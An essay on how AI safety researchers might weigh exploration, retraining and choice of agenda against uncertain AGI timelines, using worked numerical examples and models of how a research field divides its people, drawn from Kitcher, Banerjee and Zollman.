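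Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

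In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thinks the group moved in the right direction but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 a little below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. According to Inc. Russia, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November.

Others expect AGI much later. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether the prediction "AGI 2027" can be graded, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and proven forecasters gave a median of 2050. The panel used a demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel also answered in April and May, before the news that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast.

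The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should hold a wide spread of timelines rather than settle on short or long ones, because well-informed experts still disagree. His own median for AI with truly transformative effects is 2038, and his 80% interval is 3 to 100 years. He later told Wiblin that he still couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months.

The evidence is also disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, so forecasts built on them overestimate what AI can do in real research. Inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

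On the other side, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Proven forecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, and Todd says he did too. AI company leaders overestimated it, but only slightly.

Todd's scores are a reason for Ruth to give the slow forecasts less weight than she did in the spring. They are a much weaker reason to adopt the date of whichever group has moved fastest, because being right about 18 months of progress doesn't show who is right about the next step, in which AI goes from helping researchers to replacing them. 80,000 Hours takes a middle position. In a note to *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it places more probability on AGI between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but doesn't give either more than 50%.

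### The same choice over different horizons

Ruth could also do a trial shorter than a year. Suppose a three-month test of control gives the right answer 80% of the time. The probability that she is very good at control is 0.2. If she is, the test gives a positive result with probability 0.8. If she isn't, it gives a false positive with probability 0.2.

1. The chance of a good result is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.
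2. Half of the good results are correct (0.16 out of 0.32), so after one she can expect 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.7 units a year in control, and she moves.
3. After a bad result she stays in interpretability and produces 1 unit a year.
4. Her average is 0.32 × 1.7 + 0.68 × 1 = 1.224 units a year, for T − 0.25 years.

The test beats staying when 1.224 × (T − 0.25) is greater than T, which is true when she has more than about 1.4 years ahead of her. The one-year trial needs 3.5. To find where the longer trial overtakes the shorter one, set their totals equal:

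1.4 × (T − 1) = 1.224 × (T − 0.25)

This gives a horizon of about 6.2 years. Below that, the three-month test is better even though it is wrong one time in five.

She could run an even shorter test. A two-week test that is right 65% of the time raises her average to 1.092 units a year, which makes up for the time spent testing in less than six months. The table shows her expected total for each option.

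| Years ahead | Stay | Two-week test | Three-month test | One-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 3.37 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.42 | 5.81 | 5.60 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 8.69 | 9.49 | 9.80 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 10.88 | 11.93 | 12.60 |

In this example, a shorter horizon favours shorter trials before it rules out exploring altogether. Ruth should prefer the year-long trial if her horizon is longer than 6.2 years, the three-month test if it is between 2 and 6.2 years, and the two-week test if it is under 2 years. She should skip exploring only if her work will stop mattering within about six months. People who expect AGI in three years and conclude that they have no time to explore are probably considering only long trials.

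Even a quick test is worthless to Ruth if it isn't accurate enough to change her decision. With these payoffs, a test that is right less than about 55% of the time should never lead her to move, because even after a good result she would expect to do better in interpretability.

Her real offer, the six-month placement, falls between the options in the table. If it were right 90% of the time, it would beat staying at any horizon above 2.1 years, and it would beat both the three-month test and the one-year trial at horizons between about 4 and 8.5 years.

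These figures all assume that Ruth learns nothing more after the test, so if a false positive led her to move to control, she would stay there permanently at 0.4 units a year. In reality she would notice the mistake. If a year of ordinary work in control revealed it and she could then return without loss, the three-month test would beat the one-year trial at every horizon up to about 12 years, instead of 6.2. Short tests are therefore better than the table suggests for anyone who can go back, as Ruth's employer has promised she can.

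The information may also lose value over time. One writer on policy careers argued in 2026 that AI is changing so quickly that people should retry things that failed a few months earlier. What Ruth learns about how much control matters could be out of date in two years, but what she learns about her own temperament should last longer.

### A spread is not the same as its median

The table gives the right answer only for someone who knows her horizon. Suppose Ruth thinks she has a 40% chance of a two-year horizon, a 30% chance of five years and a 30% chance of fifteen. Her median is five years, and the table's answer for five years is the three-month test.

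But the totals rise in a straight line with the horizon, as long as the trial is shorter than the horizon, so the average total depends on the average horizon. Hers is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 6.8 years. At that average, the one-year trial gives her 8.1 units, the three-month test 8.0 and staying 6.8. The one-year trial is slightly better because she gains so much from it in the 30% of cases where she has fifteen years.

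Timeline forecasts usually peak a few years away and have a long tail. A person who plans around her median will tend to explore less than she should, and one who plans around the most likely year will explore even less.

This assumes that a year of work is worth the same in every case. If Ruth thought her work would count double in the two-year case, perhaps because so few people would be ready for it, the three-month test would win by 8.9 to 8.7. Most of the disagreement about short timelines depends on this kind of weighting.

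### Exploring for 5 to 20% of ten years

80,000 Hours' range of 5 to 20% gives six months to two years of exploration over a ten-year horizon, and three months to a year over a five-year one. Ruth's placement just reaches the lower limit for ten years.

The percentage may not apply as well to a shorter career. In the earlier calculation with sixteen jobs, the best policy raised the total by about 35% compared with settling in the first. A ten-year career holds only four such jobs. The best policy is still to look at one before settling, which takes a quarter of the time and so exceeds the range. But it raises the total by only about 10%, from 2.0 to 2.2.

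The right share of time to spend exploring depends on how long each trial takes as well as on the horizon. Many trials in AI safety last three months, so a researcher with ten years could try three or four areas within the 5 to 20% range, but only one in academia, where each move might take two years.

### Ability rises while leverage falls

As AI timelines have shortened, Todd has given less weight to career capital and exploration value when comparing jobs, but he doesn't ignore them. To show why, he argues that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive makes up for that year after "roughly four or five years".

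The formula for Ruth's trial also covers Todd's example. If a person spends one year gaining a fraction g in output, she comes out ahead when

T > 1 + 1/g

With g = 0.2 she breaks even after six years, including the year of training. Over a five-year horizon she produces 4.8 units instead of 5, so Todd's advice that such a person should still make the investment is slightly optimistic on these assumptions. The assumption that matters most is that she produces nothing during the training year. If she worked at half her usual rate that year, she would break even after 3.5 years. If she produced nothing that year but the training made her 50% more productive, she would break even after three years, and Todd points out that retraining often brings gains of more than 20%.

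The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, gives a smaller example, in which a short search is worthwhile even over a two-year horizon. If someone will probably stay in her next job for two years, and two more months of searching would find one that pays 10% more, she gives up two months' pay to gain 2.4 months' pay.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd considers which years to aim for under his three scenarios. In the first, AI companies automate AI research within a few years, and general-purpose AGI follows in about 2028 to 2030. In the second, bottlenecks such as a shortage of computing power delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. The third is the long plateau.

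Some people tell Todd that everyone should act as if the first scenario is certain, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would matter most. Todd replies that a new student might not even have graduated by 2029, and that someone who has spent ten years working her way up in government might have 10 or 100 times as much influence as a fresh graduate. A person's ability to help rises over time while the leverage of AI work falls, so he concludes that the best year to aim for is where the two curves cross. On average, he thinks people should act as if they had a little more time than the shortest scenario gives them.

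The picture of crossing curves is a simplification. A person's impact in a year is her ability multiplied by her leverage. It peaks when another year's gain in ability would no longer make up for the fall in leverage. Suppose leverage falls by 20% a year. A newcomer whose ability grows by 60% in her first year, 40% in her second, 25% in her third and 10% in her fourth will peak after two or three years. An expert whose ability grows by 5% a year is at her peak now. Todd similarly advises younger people to lean towards the medium-term scenarios and says established people can focus on the short ones.

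The newcomer's answer depends entirely on how fast leverage falls. If it halved every year, none of her gains would make up for the loss, and she too should do whatever she can today. Ruth is between the two cases because she is established enough to contribute to interpretability immediately but would be partly new to AI control.

Todd described this framework in May, and in October he concluded that he had underestimated the pace of progress. Anyone who uses the framework should now put more probability on the first scenario, though the framework itself doesn't depend on the dates.

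### Choosing the plan with the highest weighted impact

A forum post from a few years ago turns similar reasoning into a procedure. Its title is *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, where "argmax" means the option with the highest value and the "~" means roughly. Readers should:

1. Write down how likely they think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. Write down what they would do if they were certain of each date.
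3. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe.
4. Work towards the plan whose impact is highest after weighting it by the probability of its date.

The post responded to people who came to believe in short timelines and immediately dropped everything for research that might produce results quickly, often without the experience to contribute much.

Suppose a graduate gives 2027 a probability of 0.4, 2032 a probability of 0.35 and 2042 a probability of 0.25. If she were certain of 2027, she would start work now and have an impact of 1. For 2032 she would do a fellowship first and have an impact of 3, and for 2042 she would do a PhD and have an impact of 6. Multiplying each impact by the probability of its date gives 0.4, 1.05 and 1.5, so she should do the PhD.

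This gives each plan credit only in the world it was made for. The next table adds invented impacts for the other worlds.

| Plan | 2027 (0.4) | 2032 (0.35) | 2042 (0.25) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start work now | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.43 |
| Fellowship, then work | 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 2.17 |
| PhD | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1.85 |

The fellowship now has the highest average because it is fairly good in two of the three worlds. The post allows for this by advising people who dislike risk to blend their plans. But filling in the whole table is the correct way to calculate the average, even for people who don't mind risk.

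One reader objected that people overestimate how long they need before they can contribute, since a few researchers did useful work in their first year, although they generally had some background in machine learning. If the graduate could have twice the impact by starting now (2, 3 and 4), starting now would come out ahead, with an average of 2.85. Another reader, who expected AGI within five years, said that the three dates would mislead people who shared his views into being no help, and the author replied that people could choose their own dates. This objection is stronger now that 2027 is only weeks away.

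The most important objection for Ruth is that the procedure ignores the value of learning. Someone who imagines being certain of a date and of her impact has no reason to choose a plan that would teach her about either. As one commenter put it, revisiting the plan often isn't enough if the plan doesn't produce new evidence. Ruth can correct this by adding the trial to her table as a separate plan, with its average impact across its possible results.

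### What a PhD costs

A PhD takes four to six years, much longer than any trial Ruth is considering, so timelines should matter far more to people thinking about one. Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, disagreed in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, a 2023 forum post. He starts with a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, which had a median date for AGI of July 2027. The full forecast gave a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived by the site's definition, and a 41% chance that it would take more than six years. If it hadn't arrived yet, the chance of more than six years was therefore 41/91, or 45%.

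If any work done after AGI is useless, as Lawsen assumed, a six-year delay leaves a career with 45% of its value. So the delay is worthwhile if it makes the person a little more than twice as effective.

The answer depends heavily on whose forecast goes into it. The milestones below differ, so the rows give only a rough comparison.

| Forecast | Delay | Chance that the milestone is still ahead |
|---|---|---|
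| Metaculus in 2023, used by Lawsen | 6 years | 45% |
| Kokotajlo in early 2026, quoted by Ord | about 7 years | 37% |
| Ord in 2026 | 5 years | 80% |
| Lifland and colleagues in November 2026 | about 1 year | 35 to 65% |

The last row is their forecast for AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Someone who believes it loses about as much from a fourteen-month delay as Lawsen's reader lost from a six-year delay. Under Ord's forecast, a five-year project loses only a fifth of its value. Ord concludes that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will probably still be her best option about half the time after she allows for timelines.

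Lawsen's calculation also considers only whether a person finishes training in time. It seems more realistic to count the years she works. Suppose she works for 3 years on average if AGI comes within six years, 14 if it comes later but before 2050, and 35 otherwise. With the Metaculus figures, she can then expect 10.5 working years if she starts now and 6.1, or 58% as many, if she starts after a six-year delay. Long careers are unlikely, but they account for a large share of her expected working years.

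Lawsen also argues that a PhD is not really a delay. PhD students do research, and some have published important alignment work. Lawsen compares a PhD to a junior research job, though the first year or two of an American PhD is often mostly classes. Some careers also require the degree, so skipping it means choosing a different career rather than starting the same one sooner.

He recommends thinking mainly about personal fit, including how well the student gets on with a particular supervisor and research group. But he accepts that a PhD looks worse on very short timelines if the student can't work on anything relevant to alignment or hasn't yet checked whether she could get a job without the degree.

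### Is a year now worth more than a year later?

A commenter agreed with Lawsen about fit but thought that he had understated the urgency. Lawsen's calculation assumes that work is equally valuable in every year before AGI. The commenter estimated that the AI safety community was growing by more than 40% a year, and would probably still be growing by 10 to 20% when the main danger arrived. Each researcher adds less as the field fills up, so a year of extra work now could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one in ten years' time. (Growth of 10 to 20% a year compounds to between 2.6 and 6.2 over ten years, so the top of that range relies on faster growth at the start.)

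The commenter added that some work can't be done in parallel. A hundred people working for one year won't achieve nearly as much as ten people working for ten years, because some questions only become clear once others have been answered.

If each year's work is worth 15% more than the same work a year later, the PhD student in the previous example keeps about 25% of her career's value instead of 58%, and would have to become four times as effective to break even. If she does half as much useful work during the PhD as she would have done in a job, she would only have to become two and a half times as effective. Varying these two assumptions within a reasonable range changes the required gain more than moving her median date by a few years.

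The same idea gives a simple test for Ruth's trial. Suppose her work loses value in proportion to the growth of the field, at a rate r a year. Even if she had an unlimited number of years ahead of her, taking the one-year trial would push all of her useful work back by a year and divide its value by 1 + r. Because the trial multiplies her output by 1.4, it pays only if

1.4 / (1 + r) > 1

The trial therefore breaks even when the field grows by 40% a year, which is the commenter's estimate. It is clearly worthwhile at 20% growth if her horizon is long, but at 50% it isn't worthwhile however long her horizon is. The three-month test delays her so little that it would still be worthwhile if the field more than doubled every year.

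The assumption that a researcher's value falls in proportion to the size of the field is probably too pessimistic. Lawsen replied that work just before AGI can be better targeted, because people will know more about what AGI looks like. Research leads may also become more valuable as the field grows, if most newcomers are juniors who need direction. Lawsen added that training removes the most junior years of a career instead of delaying every year of it, so the person loses her least productive work. This applies less to Ruth, who would give up some years in which she is already productive.

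The commenter also suggested that people should act as if timelines are shorter than they really are. A community that gives equal probability to AGI within ten years, to medium timelines and to long ones might divide its effort 70%, 15% and 15%. If it divides effort in proportion to probability times leverage, this split implies that work aimed at the short case has about 4.7 times (70/15) the leverage of work aimed at either of the others.

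Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, gives reasons to doubt such a large difference. It compares worlds in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Short timelines are more neglected and carry a greater risk of AI takeover, but longer timelines leave more time to train researchers, raise money and work out what to do.

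The value of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would otherwise be. Forethought estimates that the future would be 30 to 50% more valuable if AI research is automated by 2035 instead of 2027, mostly because a slower transition carries less risk of extreme concentration of power. A researcher who thinks the two timelines are equally likely, and who could cut the risk of a takeover by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline, should therefore focus on 2027 only if she could cut the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

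The answer depends on the person. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start direct work immediately pass this test, while donors do better to focus on longer timelines. Ruth probably passes it in interpretability. A new graduate who has never run an experiment probably doesn't, and neither of them could work out what to do from a 70/15/15 split for the whole field.

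### When investing wins even if timelines are probably short

The first-year student who questioned the idea of personal fit also compared sprinting into technical AI safety research with staying at university to build foundations. In the student's example, sprinting has an impact of 5 on short timelines and 2 on medium timelines, while staying has an impact of 0 on short timelines and 50 on medium timelines. If the two timelines are equally likely, the expected impact is 3.5 for sprinting and 25 for staying.

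Let p be the probability of short timelines. Sprinting wins when

5p + 2(1 − p) > 50(1 − p)

which is true when p is above 48/53, or about 91%. The student concludes that few people should be that confident, and that it is better to bet on the world where you have the most leverage than on the one you think most likely.

The algebra is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the figure of 50, which means that investing makes the student 25 times as useful on medium timelines as sprinting does. Todd's example of the official with ten years in government suggests that a multiple that large is possible in policy, but it seems high for research, where a newcomer who starts now also learns on the job.

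The 2 is also odd, because a sprinter with more time should achieve more, not less, unless she burns out. If investing gave 20 on medium timelines and sprinting gave 10, the threshold would fall to 67%. If investing gave 10 and sprinting gave 2, it would be 62%.

These lower thresholds fall inside the range of current forecasts. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that all white-collar work will be automated before 2028. That is well below 91%, so the student's original numbers favour investing even for these forecasters. With the lower payoffs, the most confident of them should sprint and the least confident should invest. The student would learn more about which to choose by finding out how much useful work people like her have done in their first two years than by reading another forecast.

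### Learning too late

Lawsen also told the commenter that wrongly assuming short timelines is easier to correct than wrongly assuming long ones, which matters to anyone who plans to revise their choice later. If Ruth acts as if timelines are short and they turn out to be long, she will notice as the years pass and can then start a PhD or a long trial. If she makes the opposite mistake, she may find out only when AGI arrives, too late to do anything differently. This favours acting as if timelines are somewhat shorter than she believes.

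Suppose, for example, that there is a 60% chance that a researcher has three years and a 40% chance that she has fifteen. She can work directly and produce 1 unit a year, or she can train for three years, producing nothing in that time, and then produce 2 units a year.

- If she trains first, she gets nothing in the short case and 24 units in the long one, for an average of 9.6.
- If she works directly for as long as she can, she gets 3 or 15 units, for an average of 7.8.
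- If she works directly for three years and then trains once she sees that she has more time, she gets 3 or 21 units, for an average of 10.2.

Starting with direct work is slightly better because she can revise her plan, although it delays her training by three years. If she could never revise her plan, training first would be better.

However, as Lawsen pointed out, it is also easier to drop out of a PhD than to get into one. If the researcher who trains first had a year's warning of the short case, she could leave after two years and produce 1 unit in the third. Her average would then also be 10.2, and the asymmetry would disappear.

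A researcher might get some warning that timelines have shortened. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved by more than a year during 2026, and anyone following them in November knew that some well-informed people expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. But the same forecasters had seemed much less worried in the spring, and the next change could come with three months' notice or none. A researcher who starts with direct work also needs the discipline to reconsider that choice later, because after three years she will have colleagues, a reputation and a salary, and people tend to stay where they are.

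A sensible plan has to work on both short and longer timelines. thezvi writes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would leave, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. Companies or governments may also decide to slow AI development, a possibility that the AI Futures Project explicitly excludes from its forecasts.

By this standard, Ruth's six-month placement does fairly well. If it is right 90% of the time, she ends up with 1.97 units instead of 2 if she has only two years, and about 12.5 instead of 10 if she has ten. She loses a lot, about a third of what she would otherwise have done, only if her horizon is close to a single year. If she thought that likely, she could ask the control team to start with two weeks.

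## When individual choices add up to a good field and when they do not

The good Ruth can do in AI control depends on how many people already work on it, which her calculations so far don't take into account. A field portfolio is the division of a field's researchers among its agendas, and a good portfolio gives the whole field its best chance of success with the people it has. Advisers speak to one person at a time, so they may naturally assume that if each researcher explores and specialises sensibly, the field will end up well spread.

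### A hundred researchers and two agendas

Imagine a field of 100 equally able researchers and two agendas, either of which would solve the problem if it worked. Call them the favourite and the outsider. With n people, their chances of success are:

favourite: 0.6 × (1 − e^(−n/20))

outsider: 0.3 × (1 − e^(−n/20))

The 0.6 and the 0.3 are the chances that each idea would work with unlimited people. The bracket gives the share of that chance that n people reach. Twenty people reach 63% of it, and each additional twenty close 63% of the remaining gap, so the first person in an agenda adds far more than the sixtieth.

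If the two agendas succeed or fail independently, with chances F and O of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − F)(1 − O).

| In the favourite | In the outsider | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.64 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.67 |
| 62 | 38 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.30 |

If each of the 100 researchers picks the agenda that is more likely to work, they all join the same one, and the field's chance of success is about 0.60. If about 62 joined that agenda and 38 joined the other, the chance would be about 0.68. The field does worse in the first case even though nobody misjudged the agendas.

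The first ten people to leave the favourite bring just over half of the gain. With 50 to 75 people in the favourite, the result is within a percentage point of the best, so the field loses little by getting the proportions somewhat wrong, as long as it avoids the extremes.

The right split also depends on the size of the field. With 25 researchers, all of them should join the favourite, because it is still so short of people that the 25th person there adds more than the first person in the outsider would. With 100, at least one person should join the outsider even if its ceiling is only just over 1%. A small field may therefore be right to concentrate on one idea, but the same concentration could be a mistake after a few years of growth.

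Spreading researchers across two agendas helps less if a single discovery about how models work would make both fail, because the less favoured agenda is then poor insurance.

### What one more person adds

When all 100 researchers work on the favourite, they each add an average of 0.6 percentage points to the chance of success. But the hundredth researcher's marginal contribution, the difference she makes by joining, is only 0.02 points. As the first person to work on the outsider, she would add about 0.6 points, even though a success there counts only if the favourite fails. She would do nearly thirty times as much good by moving.

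The formula that multiplies an option's average impact by personal fit can mislead when a research agenda is crowded. An outsider can sometimes estimate the average by dividing what the agenda has achieved by the number of people working on it, but that average can greatly overstate what a newcomer would add.

Now suppose the 100 researchers arrive one at a time, and each joins the agenda where she would raise the field's overall chance the most, given where the others are. The first 26 join the favourite. The 27th joins the outsider, and later arrivals divide almost evenly between the two. Their individual choices produce the best split without anyone assigning them places.

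So the assumption is true for people who share a goal, know where the others are and agree about the agendas' prospects. A forum essay, *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, similarly argues that scientists who really want the truth would choose neglected areas of their own accord. AI safety should do relatively well here, since many of its researchers chose it to reduce a risk rather than to win a prize.

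The post *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* asks its readers how the field would change if everyone followed its procedure. One reader answered that if everyone did a PhD, the community would produce less research in the meantime, and other machine learning researchers would have less to engage with. Another thought a researcher would be more useful in a field of 300 than in a field of 1,500. That is often right, but the size of the whole field is only a rough guide to how much a newcomer adds. Someone who joins an agenda with five people in a field of 1,500 may add more than the two-hundredth person on the most popular agenda in a field of 300.

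### Chemists who want the prize

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule and who choose their methods without thinking about the group. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual chemist better odds, so everyone uses X-rays, but only model-building would have worked.

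Kitcher's first version uses the same type of curve as the example above, but assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. The best number of people to put on the better method is then

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where N is the number of researchers, p₁ and p₂ are the ceilings, and k measures how quickly a method responds to extra people. With the figures above (k is 1/20), this gives 57 to 43. The chance of success is 0.83, compared with 0.60 if everyone joins the favourite. The gain is nearly three times as large as it was for independent agendas, because two successes never coincide and so neither is wasted. Kitcher says his conclusions would be qualitatively similar without the assumption, and they are, but anyone who takes the size of the benefit from his version will exaggerate it for agendas that could both work.

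He then replaces the high-minded chemists with selfish ones. Whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and if a method succeeds, each person using it is equally likely to be the winner. A chemist therefore joins the method with the highest chance of success per head, and crowding puts her off. When methods respond quickly to extra people, the community settles at about

n = p₁N / (p₁ + p₂)

which is 67 to 33 here. The curves in the example respond more slowly, and working it out exactly gives 72 to 28. If the agendas are independent and each carries its own prize, the field's chance of success is 0.678, hardly below the best possible 0.682. Kitcher concludes that ambition, which people often blame for distorting science, can sometimes divide scientists better than a disinterested wish to follow the best method.

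Prize-seekers respond to the average contribution, though, and this can keep them all in one agenda. In Kitcher's second version, an agenda makes little progress until it has a critical mass of people. Suppose each agenda needs 30 people to reach its ceiling and all 100 are in the favourite. Each prize-seeker there has a 0.6% chance of winning. If she moved to the outsider alone, her chance would be about 0.1%, so she stays, and so does everyone else. But if a laboratory of eight moves together, each member's chance is about 0.66%, and others then gain by following until the split is 67 to 33. Kitcher's slightly uncomfortable conclusion is that a lab director who can take graduate students along may make a field more flexible.

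Someone who considers her marginal contribution escapes this trap on her own. The favourite has 70 more people than it can use, so she gives up no impact by leaving it and adds a little to the outsider.

Kitcher admits that his model leaves out differences in talent and that real scientists don't know the probabilities it uses. But he argues that they have a rough sense of when a method has too many or too few people, and that his numbers are an idealised version of that sense. That seems fair when the choice is between two ways of finding a molecule's structure, but AI safety researchers have much less of a track record to base even a rough sense on.

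### Copying other people's judgements

People who can't judge an agenda's prospects well have good reason to look at what others chose. In a 1992 model of herding, the economist Abhijit Banerjee showed how this can go wrong even if everybody reasons correctly.

Suppose 100 newcomers choose in turn between interpretability and control. Published work slightly favours interpretability. Each newcomer also has private evidence, perhaps from a conversation or a small project, and everyone's is equally reliable. They see what earlier newcomers chose but not why.

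1. The first newcomer's private evidence favours interpretability, so she joins it.
2. The second newcomer's evidence favours control. He can tell from her choice that hers pointed the other way. The two cancel out, the published work tips the balance, and he joins interpretability.
3. The third newcomer knows that the second would have joined interpretability whatever his evidence showed, so his choice tells her nothing. She is in exactly the position he was in, and joins interpretability too.

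Everyone after her does the same. If the other 99 all had private evidence in favour of control, none of it would become public. An observer would see 100 people who agree, although their choice rests on the published work and one person's evidence.

If control really is better and each person's private evidence is right 70% of the time, there is a 38% chance that the whole group ends up in interpretability. If the 100 people pooled their evidence instead, they would almost never choose the wrong field.

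Unlike the people in Banerjee's model, real newcomers can talk to each other, but they often pass on conclusions without the reasons. A student who hears from five people that an agenda is promising may have heard one senior researcher's opinion five times. Newcomers can reduce this problem by writing down their own view before asking around, and by asking people what they have seen for themselves. Ruth has two years of first-hand evidence about interpretability, so she would help newcomers more by telling them what worked and what didn't than by telling them what to work on.

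Sharing evidence doesn't remove the problem entirely. In models the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2007 and 2010, scientists honestly share all their data with their contacts, and the group can still settle on the wrong answer. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes and tests the earlier model. In that model, each scientist chooses between a familiar method that works half the time and a new one that works either slightly more or slightly less often. She uses whichever she thinks is better, sees how often it succeeds in, say, 1,000 attempts, and updates her beliefs using her own results and those of her contacts.

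Only people who use the new method learn anything about it. An unlucky run of results can persuade everyone that it is worse, and once they all go back to the familiar method, there are no new data to reveal the mistake. Zollman found that a group in which everyone sees all the results settles faster but is wrong more often than one in which each scientist talks only to two neighbours. In the sparse group, unlucky results reach fewer people, so a few scientists keep testing the new method.

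In a well-known case from medicine, most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers after a large 1954 study of stomach biopsies found no bacteria living there. The study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the theory about thirty years later and went on to win a Nobel Prize for it.

Zollman's simulation is not a good reason for AI safety researchers to read less of each other's work. Rosenstock and colleagues ran it over a much wider range of conditions, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten scientists and 1,000 attempts a round, the sparse group's advantage falls below two percentage points when the new method works 51% of the time, and vanishes by 52.5%. With 100 scientists and a far smaller gap between the methods, the fully connected group still finds the better one 99.12% of the time and takes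 20 rounds, while the sparse group finds it 100% of the time and takes 1,977.

The sparse group therefore does better only when learning is hard because there are few researchers, little data at a time and hardly any difference between the options. Parts of AI safety probably meet these conditions. A single agenda may have only a handful of teams, and their results are weak evidence about whether it reduces risk. But Rosenstock and colleagues caution that such simple models correspond only loosely to any real community. They also prefer that everyone keep sharing everything while some people stubbornly continue to test the less promising option. Their simulations support this more strongly than they support secrecy, since all the models they discuss need some temporary disagreement to work well.

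### Trials that pay for the field but not for the researcher

Somebody has to test unpopular, risky ideas, but doing so may not be in that researcher's own interest. In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) simulated scientists who chose their own research and concluded that in some situations a field would do better if somebody encouraged unpopular, risky work.

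In their model, as Rosenstock and colleagues describe it, eight scientists choose between a safe option that always pays 0 and a risky one that pays 1 on average but varies enormously. Each takes the option that has paid better so far, but with a fixed probability she tries the other one. If scientists rarely explore, a sparse network does better. If they explore about a third of the time, a fully connected network does better, because there are then plenty of tests and everyone benefits from seeing the results. Here too, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the network hardly matters when the better option is easy to recognise.

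A small example shows why individuals explore too little. Ten researchers each have five years of work ahead and produce 1 unit of good a year in their current area. In a new area, there is a 20% chance that any of them would produce 1.5 units a year and an 80% chance that any of them would produce 0.4. One of them could find out which is true by spending a year on a trial that produces nothing.

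If she considers only her own output, she should refuse. After the trial she can expect 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1 units a year for four years, or 4.4 in total, compared with 5 if she stays. But if she tells her nine colleagues what she found, each can expect to gain 0.1 units a year for four years without doing a trial. Together they gain 3.6 units while she loses 0.6, so the group is 3 units better off. Each of the ten would prefer that someone else do the trial, so quite possibly nobody does, which economists call a free-rider problem. A researcher who counts the field's output instead of her own would do the trial.

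The calculation applies to what a trial reveals about the area, since what Ruth learns about her own fit for control is useful mainly to her. The more a trial tests the agenda, the stronger the case for doing it, even when it looks like a slightly bad choice for the person doing it.

Colleagues benefit from a trial only if they hear about it. In the example, the new area disappoints four times out of five, and a researcher who quietly returns to her old work leaves the next person to spend another year finding out the same thing. One reader of the argmax post argued that explaining why a project failed might help 100 other groups, and so could do more good than the next exciting idea. A write-up that takes two weeks and spares a single team a three-month dead end saves about six times as much time as it took. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did something like this when it announced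 that simpler methods had beaten its sparse autoencoders.

Leaving failures unreported also distorts newcomers' choices. Suppose one experiment in ten works in each of two agendas, and people write up only the ones that work. If 90 people run one experiment each in the first agenda and ten do so in the second, a newcomer will find nine papers on the first and one on the second. The first agenda will look far more productive, although the success rates are the same.

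### Not knowing where the others are

Counting one's marginal contribution requires at least a rough idea of who is working on what. (How researchers are actually divided among the AI safety agendas is a separate question.)

Not knowing what others are doing is less harmful than one might expect. Suppose all 100 researchers know that the best split is 62 to 38, but none of them can see what the others choose. If each joins the favourite with probability 0.62, the number there will be within ten of 62 about 97% of the time, and the field loses only about a tenth of a percentage point on average. Few people would choose a career at random, but differences in taste, background and opportunity may spread researchers out in much the same way.

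The damage is greater when many people react to the same news. Suppose the split is 90 to 10 and a widely read post points out that the outsider is neglected. Each of the 90 correctly calculates that one more person would add more there. If 60 of them switch, the split becomes 30 to 70 and the field's chance falls from 0.64 to 0.62, even though the post was accurate when it was written and all 60 followed its advice.

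Slow feedback makes it more likely that too many people will move into a neglected area. A researcher who decides to retrain today may publish nothing in her new area for a year, and until then the area will look as neglected as before and keep attracting people. Before acting on a claim that an area is neglected, it is sensible to find out how old the claim is and how many others have recently read it. People already working in the area are the best to ask because they notice new applicants first.

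### Jobs and credit

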